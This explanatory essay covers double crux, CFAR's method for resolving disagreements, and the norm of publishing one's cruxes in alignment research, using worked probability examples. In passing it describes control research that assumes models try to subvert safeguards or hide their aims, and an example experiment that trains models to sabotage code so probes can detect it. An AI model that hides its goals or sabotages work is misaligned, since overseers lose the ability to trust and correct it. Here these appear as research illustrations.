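# Double crux and the public stating of cruxes in alignment research

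## Background: double crux and the choice of alignment research

A crux is a belief that a person could not give up without also changing their mind about something else. Double crux is a method in which two people who disagree look for a shared crux on which they hold opposite views. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed the method in the mid-2010s for disagreements of all kinds, from school uniforms to the choice of a charity. It caught on among people who work on AI safety. A broader expectation also developed that researchers should say publicly which beliefs their work depends on and what would make them change course.

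Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems so capable that nobody can check everything they do. Suppose two alignment researchers, Ruth and Daniel, have money for one project over the next year. Ruth wants to improve the training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text, so that it behaves well in the first place. Daniel wants to work on control, which means designing safeguards that would work even if the model tried to subvert them. They have read the same papers and respect each other, but after several meetings neither has changed their mind.

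### Why results do not settle the matter

In many fields, two people who disagree about which project to fund could try both on a small scale and compare the results. In alignment research, a small trial can measure within weeks things like how often a newly trained model misbehaves or how often a safeguard catches planted sabotage. But the two people want to know which project lowers the chance that a much more capable system later does serious harm. Evidence about that comes years after the money is spent, and it may never come if no disaster happens, because nobody can easily tell whose work prevented one or whether there was anything to prevent.

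The systems that worry Ruth and Daniel most do not yet exist. Experiments on present models count as evidence, but one thing they disagree about is how far the findings carry over to later systems. There is also no agreed date for when those systems will arrive. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's annual survey of the field, tabulates what the leaders of five large AI companies have said on the subject. One company's leadership expected fully automated AI research and development by mid-2027, another's some time between 2028 and 2035. The leaders' stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe ranged from about zero to 25%. A project that needs five years to produce useful results looks sensible on only some of these dates.

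Each project belongs to a research agenda, a sustained line of work on one approach to making AI systems safe, and people adopt different agendas partly because they forecast different things. Ruth's project is part of what Arb Research calls iterative alignment. The survey lists many assumptions behind this agenda, including that progress will be fairly smooth, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Control researchers suppose instead that early transformative systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, and ask how to get useful work out of them anyway. Much of Daniel's apparatus guards against a threat that doesn't exist if Ruth's assumptions hold, but if his worst case holds, her model may behave well throughout training and badly afterwards.

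Daniel only needs to think the worst case is likely enough to insure against, so much of his disagreement with Ruth is about degree. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. Ruth might have a credence of 5% that models will successfully hide their aims from their developers within a few years, and Daniel 30%. Each person's plan could be reasonable given their credence. If they didn't state these numbers, they might not notice the gap. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, and Kent then found that they meant anything from 20% to 80%.

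Funders also expect researchers to provide a theory of impact, often called a theory of change, which is an account of the steps by which a piece of research should reduce risk. The website of Arb Research's survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), has an example under "pragmatic interpretability", the use of lightweight tools to inspect and steer a model's internals. Researchers apply these tools to concrete problems and so develop monitors and controls, and the monitors then help people detect hidden goals in real systems. A good result on a present-day model is strong evidence about the early steps of this chain but much weaker evidence about the last one. A project can therefore succeed by its own measure without changing Ruth's or Daniel's mind.

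*Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most…*, an essay on the forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to do the most good with their time and money), proposes research aimed at the disputed forecasts themselves. Its author grants that existing work produces relevant evidence, for instance by exposing particular failures, but finds that hardly any of it directly addresses how difficult alignment is. The essay proposes making rival intuitions precise enough to predict different observations, and then looking for the cruxes between them.

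Identifying cruxes for a whole field is laborious. Zarncke (2026), in *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, compared research agendas with the field's open problems in one large table and tried to restate each problem as a true-or-false proposition. Many cells stayed empty, and readers could not tell whether a problem had been neglected, had dissolved, or was missing because of a coding error. One reader went through the computer code behind the entry on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue before a judge, and could not see how the results were a crux for anything. Zarncke conceded much of the criticism, and after further feedback revised the table and withdrew a claim that one neglected problem offered a separate route to alignment. Zarncke had long been familiar with the field and made an honest attempt, but it did not produce a ranking.

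Headcounts show only what companies and funders pay for. Arb Research loosely counts more than 500 full-time workers in iterative alignment, and 10 to 50 working on removing dangerous knowledge from trained models. Even inside a company, leaders may not choose what researchers work on. The survey quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they want to. So the choice of research depends a good deal on how individual researchers make up their minds, and on what they can tell one another about it.

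### How double crux arose at CFAR

CFAR started in 2012 as a spin-off of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded it. Its main product was a residential workshop, lasting several days, on forming accurate beliefs and acting on them. It had run about 60 workshops by early 2020.

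Double crux was in CFAR's curriculum by 2015. In its review of that year, CFAR described a structured format in which people stop trading arguments for their own positions and look together for the uncertainty that could change both their minds. The staff had used it at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, where people argued about which causes should get priority for scarce effort. Instructors also applied the method to internal conflicts. For example, someone who was always late and wished not to be could treat this as a disagreement between two parts of their own mind. In the same year, MIRI paid CFAR $85,000 to develop and run a three-week summer program for people with mathematical talent who might go into AI safety research, and several participants later took jobs at MIRI. CFAR was therefore training future alignment researchers while it was developing double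 crux.

Salamon (2016) described an early form of the exercise in *Why CFAR's Mission?*, after a reader asked for examples of problems that CFAR's students solve. In one example, two players without internet access looked for the crux of a disagreement about how many barrels of oil the world sold in 1970. A harder version used the question of which charities are most effective. She wrote that for larger, real problems there was "not much to point to as yet".

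The first public explanation of double crux appeared at the turn of 2017. Sabien, an educator whom CFAR had hired in 2015, wrote it for CFAR's own site and for LessWrong, the rationality community's discussion site, where *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) is dated 2 January. On its own site, CFAR called the method one of its newer concepts and said that the execution was still changing. Sabien named Galef, Critch, Salamon, Kenzi Amodei and Eli Tyre among those experimenting with it, and compared the write-up to a folk recipe. Tyre later contributed most to "Finding Cruxes", a preparatory class on how to examine the structure of one's own beliefs.

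In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on AI safety. It reasoned that the way people in the field thought together, which it called "our collective epistemology", limited such efforts more than a shortage of supporters did. Better methods of disagreement were an obvious thing to offer. Some readers had doubts about combining AI safety with the teaching of reasoning. One, who agreed that AI safety was important, worried that the combination would press people to accept the community's conclusion when they ought to think it through for themselves.

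CFAR later stopped running workshops for some years. In *Experimental Mini-Workshop (June 2025)*, Kingsley (2025) describes a small event at a summer camp as the first workshop-like thing CFAR had offered in a while. A pilot program of full workshops followed.

### The ideas behind it

The handbook names Aumann's agreement theorem as one basis for double crux. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two ideal reasoners start from the same probabilities and correctly update them on whatever evidence each receives, they cannot end up with different credences in a claim when those credences are common knowledge between them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

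Sabien concludes from Aumann's theorem that when two people keep disagreeing, either they reason differently or one has information the other lacks. This is sensible, but the theorem supports double crux less than the citation might suggest. It assumes that both people start from the same probabilities, and Ruth and Daniel did not. Two people who met Aumann's conditions would converge just by taking turns stating their estimates, without giving reasons. Double crux is for people who fall well short of those conditions and have to discuss why they believe things. Sabien acknowledges this gap. The handbook attributes the extension to disagreements of all kinds to "informal theories of social interactions" and adds that it "has yet to receive formal study".

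Falsifiability had a more direct influence. In the philosophy of science, above all in Karl Popper's work, a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. CFAR's instructions apply the same demand to a person, who should be able to complete the sentence "It would take A, B, or C to make me stop believing X". A person can fail to meet this demand even when the claim itself is falsifiable. Daniel's claim that models will learn to hide their aims may be testable, for example, but it may be that no test would change his mind. He may also hold it for reasons that the obvious test does not address.

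Yudkowsky (2008) discusses that last possibility in *Is That Your True Rejection?*, an essay from the rationality community's early years. It starts with people who said they dismissed his views on superintelligence because he had no PhD. He doubted that the missing degree had anything to do with it. He thought such people reject a strange-sounding idea at the speed of perception and, when asked why, settle on the first respectable justification they find. He used "true reason" to mean whatever actually caused them to reject the idea at that moment, which need not be the best reason available.

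Yudkowsky's main example was Eric Drexler, whose critics asked for technical details of his vision of molecular nanotechnology or told him to come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years writing up the details and got the degree, but Yudkowsky had never heard of any of those critics changing their minds. This is a single secondhand case, but the pattern is familiar to anyone who has answered all of a reluctant customer's stated objections and still lost the sale. Yudkowsky suspected that when a disagreement between two careful people outlasts the first exchange, its real sources are hard to put into words or hard to expose, since the two would otherwise have resolved it then. Double crux asks both parties to put Yudkowsky's question to themselves, and his essay also gives reason to be wary of the answers they are likely to give.

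### The concept, the procedure and the public norm

People use "crux" and "double crux" for three things that need to be judged separately: a concept, a procedure, and a public norm. The concept of a crux concerns how one person's beliefs depend on each other, and one person can use it alone. The procedure takes two people, some time, and some goodwill. Under the public norm, researchers publish the beliefs their agendas depend on, for readers they will mostly never meet.

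Success with one of these would not establish the others. In a conversation, Daniel can notice that Ruth has misunderstood him, and he can withdraw a crux that turns out not to be one. Readers of a published statement get such corrections only if its author answers them. The incentives also differ. Sabien observed that people who argue to win have reason to hide the structure of their beliefs, so that opponents will not know where to attack, and that an invitation to share underlying reasons sounds like a trap when it comes from someone they consider an enemy. Two friends can agree to set these concerns aside while they talk, but a researcher who publishes cannot make that agreement with every rival and funder who might read the statement.

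Still, the norm exists. Rob Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) recommends that people respond to an irrelevant objection by saying that it is not a crux, and then saying what sort of thing would change their minds a lot. He offered this as a basic habit of good discussion, not just for use in a special exercise. The *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* is a searchable table from The Unjournal, an organization that arranges public evaluations of research. So far it lists about 39 forum posts from April 2024 to April 2026, each tagged with a crux or a condition for changing course.

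The best argument for the norm is that it helps people who were not at the meeting. A student choosing a first project cannot spend an afternoon with every senior researcher, and a funder cannot do so with every applicant. If Daniel writes down what evidence would lead him to drop control work, they can learn which experiments bear on his agenda and hold him to his word when the results come in. Writing it down may also help Daniel, because someone who has never asked what would change their plan can carry on for years after the reason for it has gone.

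A skeptic can accept all this and still object to the expectation. Some researchers have good research taste, meaning they are skilled at picking fruitful problems, but may not be able to explain their choices. Ruth might have this skill and write a poor statement of her cruxes, while Daniel writes an excellent one about beliefs that never influenced his choice of research. A funder who relied on the statements would then back the wrong project, and younger researchers would learn to write statements rather than to pick good problems. Work that is hard to explain is already easy to overlook. Arb Research tried to include early and illegible work in its survey and reports that it mostly failed. Whether public cruxes improve the choice of research or mainly reward people who argue well depends on how often such cases occur, and on whether readers can tell them from cases in which a clear statement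 reflects sound judgment.

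## What a crux is and how it differs from a strong reason

A crux is a claim that a person's belief depends on, so that giving up the claim would change their mind about the belief. In the explanation of double crux he wrote for CFAR, Sabien uses the example of someone who believes that middle school students should wear uniforms. She believes this because she thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. If she learned that uniforms don't have this effect, she would stop supporting them, so her belief in the effect is a crux.

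Her partner opposes uniforms and dismisses the leveling effect as "optimistic bullshit". The two have a double crux if he would support uniforms on learning that the effect was real and she would oppose them on learning that it wasn't. Settling whether the effect is real would then settle their disagreement about uniforms. In the handbook, Sabien asks for slightly more, and counts the exercise as won when both people accept that uniforms are a good idea if the effect is real and a bad idea if it isn't. They can do this before anyone has looked at a study of uniforms.

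A consideration is anything that raises or lowers a person's confidence in a belief. Even a very strong consideration may not be a crux, because the person may have other reasons to keep believing B. A second supporter of uniforms might find the leveling effect just as persuasive, but also expect uniforms to save parents money and make mornings easier. She would still support uniforms if she stopped believing in the leveling effect, so it isn't a crux for her.

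### Variations on the definition

Some people would change their mind only if two or more of their beliefs both or all turned out to be false. In *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, Tyre calls this a conjunctive crux. His examples include a person who would quit their job to start a business only if the new work was more fulfilling and their family would not suffer financially. Tyre finds that conjunctive cruxes with two parts are common and those with three are less so. He thinks ten parts is implausible because most people can't hold that many in their heads. In Sabien's handbook, someone favors dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften class divisions. If neither effect occurred, that person might drop the idea or discover an unstated reason for liking dress codes.

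A crux also need not be the reason a person came to believe B. At one training session, a participant who thought that advertising destroys value said he would change his mind if beer commercials turned out not to destroy value. Beer commercials had not convinced him, but they were the case he felt surest of, so being wrong about them would suggest he was wrong about the rest of advertising too. Tyre calls this an evidential crux, and uses "causal crux" for a belief that led the person to B. A reader commenting on *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, another of Tyre's posts, explains why the difference matters. People who lose the belief that led them to B know why they no longer believe B, while people who lose a belief they only inferred from B still have all their original evidence and have to work out what was wrong with it.

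Many cruxes work in only one direction. Learning that a project would bankrupt the company is enough for a business owner to reject it, but learning that it wouldn't is no reason to go ahead. The definition also includes any number of useless cruxes, because a crux is worth discussing only if somebody doubts it. Tyre points out that nearly everyone who supports school uniforms would stop if they found out that uniforms eat people, so "uniforms don't eat people" technically qualifies as a crux.

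A crux is closely related to the "true rejection" described in Yudkowsky's essay. An entry that Pablo created on the Effective Altruism Forum equates a true rejection with a person's crux for rejecting a view.

### Lewis's objection

In 2017 Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued on LessWrong that double crux is based on a mistaken idea of how careful people hold beliefs. He claimed that a well-formed belief on a difficult subject draws on many considerations, some for and some against. His examples were his own views on whether MIRI was doing good work, whether God exists and whether Britain should raise its top rate of income tax. Undercutting the most important consideration would sometimes push his credence across 50%, but often would not.

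If that is right, single cruxes are rare on such subjects. Shared ones must be rarer still, "(roughly) exponentially" so in Lewis's words. Suppose each of two people has an independent one-in-five chance of holding a belief that depends on a single point. Both will hold such a belief one time in 25, and even then the points may differ. Lewis thought it would be remarkable if a believer and an atheist both based their whole view of God's existence on the argument from evil, which holds that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering. He could lose confidence in that argument and remain fairly skeptical, and a believer could accept it and still think God likely on balance.

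The independence assumption favors Lewis's argument, because people who argue with each other have usually read the same things and heard the same slogans. Sabien replied that shared cultural pressures often align their reasons. That makes a match more likely than one in 25, but it doesn't help when neither person has a crux.

A question can also be a crux for only one side of a disagreement. Lewis had bet money with the researcher Carl Shulman on the quality of MIRI's research. The outcome was a crux only for Lewis, who expected to change his mind substantially in MIRI's favor if he lost. Shulman might well keep his favorable view after losing, because it could depend on other evidence.

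Lewis's last complaint is about what it means to change one's mind. If it means crossing 50%, then a crux is defined by a boundary that seldom matters. Going from 49% to 51% changes little compared with going from 51% to near-certainty. Ruth, at 5%, and Daniel, at 30%, both think models probably won't succeed in hiding their aims within a few years, but they would still spend the money differently.

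CFAR's instructions allow for this, since a pair may start with different degrees of confidence in the same claim. Lewis answered that everyday language is too vague to distinguish "somewhat confident" from "almost certain". And if any shift in credence counts as changing one's mind, every consideration is a crux and the term adds nothing. One regular user of the method avoids this problem by counting a shift as a change of mind only when it is large enough to alter what the person does. For Daniel, that might mean a fall from 30% to below 10%, if he would stop paying for safeguards at 10%.

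### Resilience

Two people can hold the same credence with very different resilience, which is how little a credence is likely to move when new evidence or argument arrives. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, compares a coin toss with the question of whether it is before noon in a town he has never heard of. He might say 50% to both, but more thought about the coin will barely change the first figure, while a few seconds online will move the second close to 0% or 100%.

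Lewis recommends giving a precise estimate together with a guess at its resilience. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by six percentage points. Or the forecaster could give a range for what a panel of very good forecasters would say, such as 0 to 45%. Lewis thinks both are better than saying "about 10%" or "pretty unlikely". Rounding 12% to 10% introduces an error of a sixth, which carries into every later calculation, and the listener still has to guess how unsure the speaker is.

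Resilience helps explain why a genuine double crux may be no use in conversation. Lewis described how the able philosophers he knew would discuss euthanasia. A utilitarian judges acts by their consequences for well-being, and a deontologist thinks some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Both can see that their moral theories are a double crux for the practical question, but they also know that neither is likely to abandon a whole moral theory during the conversation. Instead, each offers the considerations that matter most to them, starting with those where discussion seems most likely to shift someone's credence. When discussing one consideration stops being productive, they move on to the next or end the conversation. Lewis thought "look for key considerations" covered what was good in double crux without the jargon.

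### The difference in numbers

We can use likelihood ratios to compare spread-out and concentrated support. We start with even odds on B. A consideration's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if B is true than if B is false, so a ratio of 3 triples the odds. When considerations are independent, their ratios multiply.

Five considerations that each favor B with a likelihood ratio of 3 raise the odds of B from 1:1 to 243:1, a credence of 99.6%. If one of them reversed and counted equally strongly against B, the odds would fall to 27:1. The credence would still be 96.4%, so none of the five is a crux.

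A second person's belief rests on one consideration with a likelihood ratio of 50 and four weak ones with a ratio of 1.2 each. Starting from even odds, these combine to about 104 to 1, or 99.0%, so the two people look equally confident to an observer. If the large consideration reverses, to a ratio of 1/50, the second person's credence drops to 4%.

| Support for B | Credence at the start | If the largest consideration drops out | If it reverses |
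|---|---|---|---|
| Five considerations of ratio 3 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| One of ratio 50, four of ratio 1.2 | 99.0% | 67.5% | 4.0% |

"Giving up C" can mean either coming to believe the opposite or no longer having a view because the study behind C was worthless. In the second case, shown in the column for dropping out, even the lopsided believer stays at 67.5% and still thinks B likely. People who say what would change their mind should therefore say whether they mean a contrary result or only the loss of the favorable one.

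Cruxes also become more common as confidence falls. If there are again five considerations of ratio 3, but three favor B and two oppose it, the credence is 75%. Reversing any one of the three favorable considerations lowers it to 25%, so each of the three is a crux even though the support is evenly spread. Lewis's rarity claim is therefore strongest for beliefs that many independent considerations have made nearly certain, and few alignment researchers can claim that kind of support for their forecasts.

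Even the 99.6% believer has a conjunctive crux, since the credence falls to 25% if any three of the five reasons reverse together. CFAR had allowed for such cases. If each person has something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to change their mind, Sabien advises them to say so and carry on however seems best. That is sensible, though the pair are then doing much the same thing as Lewis's philosophers.

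### The replies from CFAR

Dan Keys, who handled evaluation at CFAR, thought a typical belief had many cruxes rather than a single support. A man who wants a higher top rate of tax in Britain might change his mind if he decided that inequality was good for society, that the increase would wreck the economy, or that extra government spending was worthless. Keys also treated being a crux as a matter of degree. A drop in confidence from 90% to 60% is a bigger change of mind than a drop to 85%, but a smaller one than a drop to 10%.

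Lewis thought the tax example assumed what was in dispute. A person could stop caring about inequality and still favor the tax for other reasons, so Keys had treated ordinary considerations as if each were indispensable. Lewis seems right about the tax, but Keys had a better example, an entrepreneur who wants to start a company. She would drop the plan if the product cost too much to make or if nobody would pay for it. A plan works only if several conditions hold, and each is a candidate crux. Keys therefore advised people to practice on beliefs close to action and to leave philosophical doctrines alone. Ruth and Daniel's choice between two projects is closer to the entrepreneur's case than to a debate about God, so the method need not work on Lewis's harder examples to be useful here.

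Tyre replied that many considerations can become irrelevant together. He has many reasons to believe that objects near him accelerate downward at about 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If he learned that he was on the moon, all of them would become irrelevant at once, though none would be false. He suspected that in many stubborn disagreements, both people accept the same evidence but disagree about which of it matters, as if one assumed they were on earth and the other assumed they were on the moon. In a simplified version of a real conversation, someone presents extensive evidence of the harm that climate change will do, and the listener agrees with all of it but remains indifferent to cutting emissions, because the listener thinks the situation is already so bad that only large-scale engineering of the climate will help.

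He later generalized the point in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*. If Alice and Bob disagree strongly and their views depend on 50 factors, it would be odd for most of the factors to point one way for her and the other way for him by chance. A more general belief probably causes the differences, and that belief is the crux. This is a good answer when the considerations are correlated, but the multiplication in the table assumes they aren't. Suppose Ruth cites five encouraging experiments on present-day models. She loses little support for her view if one fails to replicate, but if she comes to doubt that results on present models carry over to much more capable ones, she loses the support of all five and returns to her original view.

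However, the general belief can be too vague to be useful. "The evidence on balance favors B" is a crux for anyone who believes B, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to look up. According to a comment under *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, a participant in one of Tyre's online sessions had roughly this experience. The disagreement was about whether advertising was bad on the whole, and the double crux was how bad its bad parts were, which felt to the participant like the original question reworded.

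Sabien's defense was that most people usually do not weigh many pieces of evidence carefully. He thought they switch sides suddenly and then collect more justifications, because twenty reasons impress people more than one, even when most of them add little. On this view, a belief often has one reason that outweighs the rest. Sabien noted that careful reasoners, who try to base their beliefs on many reasons, should therefore get less out of double crux than CFAR's average participant. About half of the participants in workshop exercises reported finding a double crux, which shows at least that people often believe they have found one.

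Lewis accepted that good reasoners seldom have cruxes, but he took this to mean that finding one is a warning sign, and that the next step should be to ask experts whether the matter really depends on that point. He added that two people who agree on a crux and settle it may both become more confident in a belief that gives one point far too much weight.

Others defended a looser standard, on which the ideal "degrades gracefully". Someone with twelve indecisive reasons for ordering pizza can still pick out the one that would most change the odds and check whether the other person disagrees about it. That is a reasonable way to choose what to talk about, and Lewis objected only that it was no longer double crux. The looser standard causes more problems in written statements. A true crux lets readers know which result should end Daniel's project. If he instead calls his strongest consideration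 a crux, that result may leave him at 96%, and readers who expected him to stop will think he has broken his word.

### The crux rule

Lewis also derived a way to check whether people who say they have found a crux really have one. If C is a crux for B, he reasoned, then B is false whenever C is false. It follows that C is true whenever B is true. C may also be true in some cases where B is false, so C must be at least as probable as B:

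P(C) ≥ P(B)

Lewis's "crux rule" is that nobody should be more confident in a belief than in its weakest crux. His example is a person who is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad and names as a crux the claim that it would cause a recession, which they think is 60% likely. That leaves a 40% chance of no recession, in which case the tax increase would not be bad, so they can be at most 60% sure that it is bad. Additional cruxes lower this limit. With three independent cruxes at 80% each, it is about 51%.

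This rule doesn't apply to considerations. Five of them together can make a person surer of B than of any one of them, and Lewis thought people who claimed a crux usually had a set of considerations like this. He offered a bet, at five to one in the other side's favor, that more than a quarter of the belief-and-crux pairs stated by CFAR alumni, or by anyone else skilled at the exercise, would break the rule. He had earlier suggested a similar test to Keys, who said that CFAR couldn't collect the data just then and that he wasn't sure he disagreed with the prediction.

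The derivation has a weak step. It reads "if I gave up C, I would change my mind about B" as "B is impossible without C". The definition of a crux says something milder. A person who gives up C and then thinks B only 30% likely has changed their mind, and there is still a 30% chance that B is true. Let q be the credence they would have in B given that C is false. Then

P(B) = P(B given C) × P(C) + q × (1 − P(C))

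and since P(B given C) cannot exceed 1,

P(B) ≤ P(C) + q × (1 − P(C)).

When q is zero, this reduces to Lewis's rule. If a crux being false only has to bring B below 50%, q can be anything below 0.5, and someone who is 60% sure of a crux can be nearly 80% sure of B. Someone can consistently be 75% sure that the tax is bad and 60% sure of a recession if, for example, they are 95% sure that the tax is bad if a recession follows and 45% sure if it doesn't, which gives a weighted average of 75%. Lewis's own example still fails, because being 90% sure of B with a crux at 60% requires a q of at least 0.75, and the recession isn't a crux for someone who would still be 75% sure without it.

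So his bet would have counted some real cruxes as violations. A fairer test would use three numbers: the person's credence in the belief, their credence in the crux, and the credence they would have in the belief if the crux were false. The third directly shows whether the person has a crux, and the other two help to check it.

The same formula works for thresholds other than 50%. Suppose Daniel's credence in hidden aims is 30%, and he would give up control research if it fell below 10%. He names as his crux that developers will train models to pursue long-term goals. If his credence in the crux is 25%, the ceiling on his credence in hidden aims is 32.5%, so his numbers are consistent, though they break Lewis's version of the rule. If his credence in the crux is only 20%, the ceiling drops to 28%, and he has to change one of his figures.

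### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Much of the disagreement over cruxes reflects a difference between two ways of making decisions. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky's essay for the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes both. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, breaks it into key questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts the conclusion that follows. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, notes the choice each would lead to and weighs these conclusions, giving little weight to any with weak support.

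Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might improve the odds of eventually colonizing space. His sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then discounts for uncertainty, halving the vaccination estimate twice and cutting the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. Only one part in 8,000 of the space estimate remains, but it is still the higher of the two, so it must have started more than 2,000 times as high. A cluster thinker given the same figures treats the space calculation as one uncertain consideration among several. Expert opinion, the track record of similar charities and the apparent quality of the organization all favor vaccination, so the cluster thinker chooses it.

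Limiting the influence of an uncertain argument, no matter how large the numbers in it, protects against a missing or badly estimated step. The economist Robin Hanson set out ten propositions in favor of paying to have one's body frozen after death, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of the ten deserved a probability of one in 100,000, or if he had overlooked an eleventh condition that unlikely, the calculation would be worthless. GiveWell judges how far to trust a line of argument by its robustness, roughly the odds that its conclusion would stay the same with more information and thought. This is close to what Lewis means by resilience.

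Cruxes suit sequence thinking because each link in a chain of necessary steps is a crux for the conclusion. A sequence thinker can say directly what would change their mind, but a cluster thinker may have no comparable answer. Karnofsky had seen intelligent cluster thinkers give a single, rather unconvincing reason when asked to explain their views. He suspected that they were weighing many things they couldn't easily observe in themselves, and had named one with relatively high weight. Anyone who refuted that reason and expected them to change their minds would be disappointed, and might wrongly conclude that they were being stubborn.

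A participant in the 2017 discussion worried that the method would do lasting harm by teaching people to recast their beliefs as chains, so that they would feel obliged to give up a belief when one link broke, even if the wider evidence still favored it. In the earlier example, a person with five considerations of ratio 3 who has learned to call one of them "my crux" might abandon B when that one reverses, even though the evidence still supports B at 96.4%. Another participant, who had watched people use double crux, reported a small effect in the opposite direction, in which people who arrived with monolithic positions began to describe a web of reasons once they looked for cruxes. Both are impressions, and the effect may well depend on whether the facilitator lets people answer that they have no single crux.

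Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it makes assumptions visible, produces unconventional ideas and leads to deeper understanding. He recommended using it to explore and discuss a question, and using cluster thinking to make the final choice between options. Following this advice, Ruth and Daniel would search for cruxes as much as they like while learning what the other believes, but would not let the crux they find decide the grant by itself.

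Research agendas complicate the advice a little, since a theory of impact is already a chain of steps. If interpretability tools reduce risk through monitors that detect hidden goals, the project seems to depend on whether such monitors can work. But the chain includes only the routes to usefulness that somebody thought to write down. Monitors that never find a hidden goal might still catch more ordinary misbehavior, and a funder who had accepted detection of hidden goals as the crux would have stopped funding the work before anyone found out.

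## How double crux is done, and the evidence from workshops

The procedure CFAR published in 2017 has five steps. Two people find a disagreement, then operationalize it by restating it so that an observation could settle it. They look for cruxes, first separately and then together, and test a promising one by imagining each answer to be true. Then they repeat the process on the crux they found. CFAR wrote the list to go with an hour-long lecture and practice activities, and Sabien warned readers that it was incomplete without them.

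A smaller dispute than Ruth and Daniel's is easier to follow through all five steps. Suppose Hanna and Luis run a five-person safety team and have money for one more hire. Hanna wants someone to do interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Luis wants someone to build evaluations, which are tests of how a model behaves.

### The five steps

A disagreement can be a clash of beliefs or a difference in confidence. Hanna is about 70% sure that interpretability is the better hire, and Luis gives it about 30%. According to Raymond Arnold's *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* (2017), people who meet to practice often fail at this point. Arnold, who wrote often about the technique on LessWrong, had watched people at meetups pick a topic such as open borders and admit within minutes that neither had a strong opinion. Hanna and Luis don't have this problem, because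 they have been arguing for a month and have to decide together.

Sabien recommends operationalizing the disagreement by talking about actions and specific cases. It is easier to say how to split the next $10,000 between research and advertising than to say which matters more. Hanna and Luis therefore stop asking whether interpretability is more important than evaluations, and ask which job they should advertise in March. They also define their terms. Luis had assumed that Hanna wanted to reverse-engineer whole networks, which he expects to take a decade. She only wants probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag signs that it is hiding something. Some of his opposition disappears at once. Tyre, in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, estimates that about half of disagreements vanish when people get specific, though he adds that this happens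 less often than people think.

Next, each of them writes a list of reasons before hearing the other's, so that neither is just reacting to the other. For people who can't say why they believe something, Sabien suggests describing the better world they expect if they get their way, or stating an exaggerated version of their view aloud and noticing which part sounds false.

Hanna writes that a strong interpretability candidate is available now, that models increasingly recognize tests, and that probes catch sabotage that people miss when they read a model's transcripts. For each reason, she asks whether she would change her mind if it no longer held. She would still want the hire if the candidate withdrew or if models stopped recognizing tests, but not if probes caught nothing that people miss. Luis writes that nobody on the team could supervise an interpretability researcher, and that a probe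 trained on one model fails on the next. He could solve the first problem with an outside adviser. When they compare lists, they see that their last reasons both concern how well probes work. They write down as a possible double crux that a probe trained on one model will catch sabotage that human reviewers miss in another model, which Hanna believes and Luis doesn't.

Sabien calls the fourth step "resonate". Luis imagines the probe works and notices that he is still reluctant, because a probe that constantly raises false alarms would be useless, so they add a limit on false alarms. Hanna imagines the probe fails and finds that she still wants the hire, in the hope that better probes will come along. She then decides that this hope is a reason to hire someone in two years' time. If she had decided it was a reason to hire now, the claim would not have been a crux for her and they would have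 gone back to their lists.

The candidate is still too vague to test, so they repeat the process. They settle on an experiment with two openly available models, which they will train to sabotage some coding tasks so that they know which transcripts are sabotaged. They will train a probe on the first model and run it on transcripts from the second, including 100 sabotaged ones that reviewers passed as clean. The probe succeeds if it flags at least 30 of the 100 and no more than 1% of the honest transcripts. The work should take two weeks. Before starting, each of them writes down three numbers.

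| | Hanna | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the probe succeeds | 70% | 20% |
| Credence in the interpretability hire if it succeeds | 90% | 80% |
| Credence in the interpretability hire if it fails | 30% | 15% |

These figures imply a current credence of 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72% for Hanna and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28% for Luis, close to what they said at the start. Either result would put them on the same side of 50% and shrink the gap between them from 44 percentage points to 10 if the probe succeeds or 15 if it fails. They have already won by the standard in Sabien's handbook chapter, because both accept that they should hire for interpretability if the probe succeeds and for evaluations if it fails.

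### What the two people need

Sabien lists four prerequisites. Both people must be able to think they might be the one who is wrong, and must assume the other came to their view for intelligible reasons. They must also believe that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody could find it, as with the number of grasshoppers alive at this moment. Finally, they need some curiosity about the truth, or at least about each other.

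The handbook includes an argument for assuming good faith. A bag contains 70% black marbles and 30% white ones, and someone has to predict each draw. Always predicting black is right 70% of the time. Predicting white 30% of the time, to match the bag, is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Sabien argues that, in the same way, people who assume good faith in everyone will misjudge fewer people than those who try to guess who the bad actors are. The arithmetic is correct, but some mistakes are worse than others, and trusting a cheat can do far more harm than suspecting an honest colleague. Sabien makes an exception when there is clear and specific evidence of bad faith.

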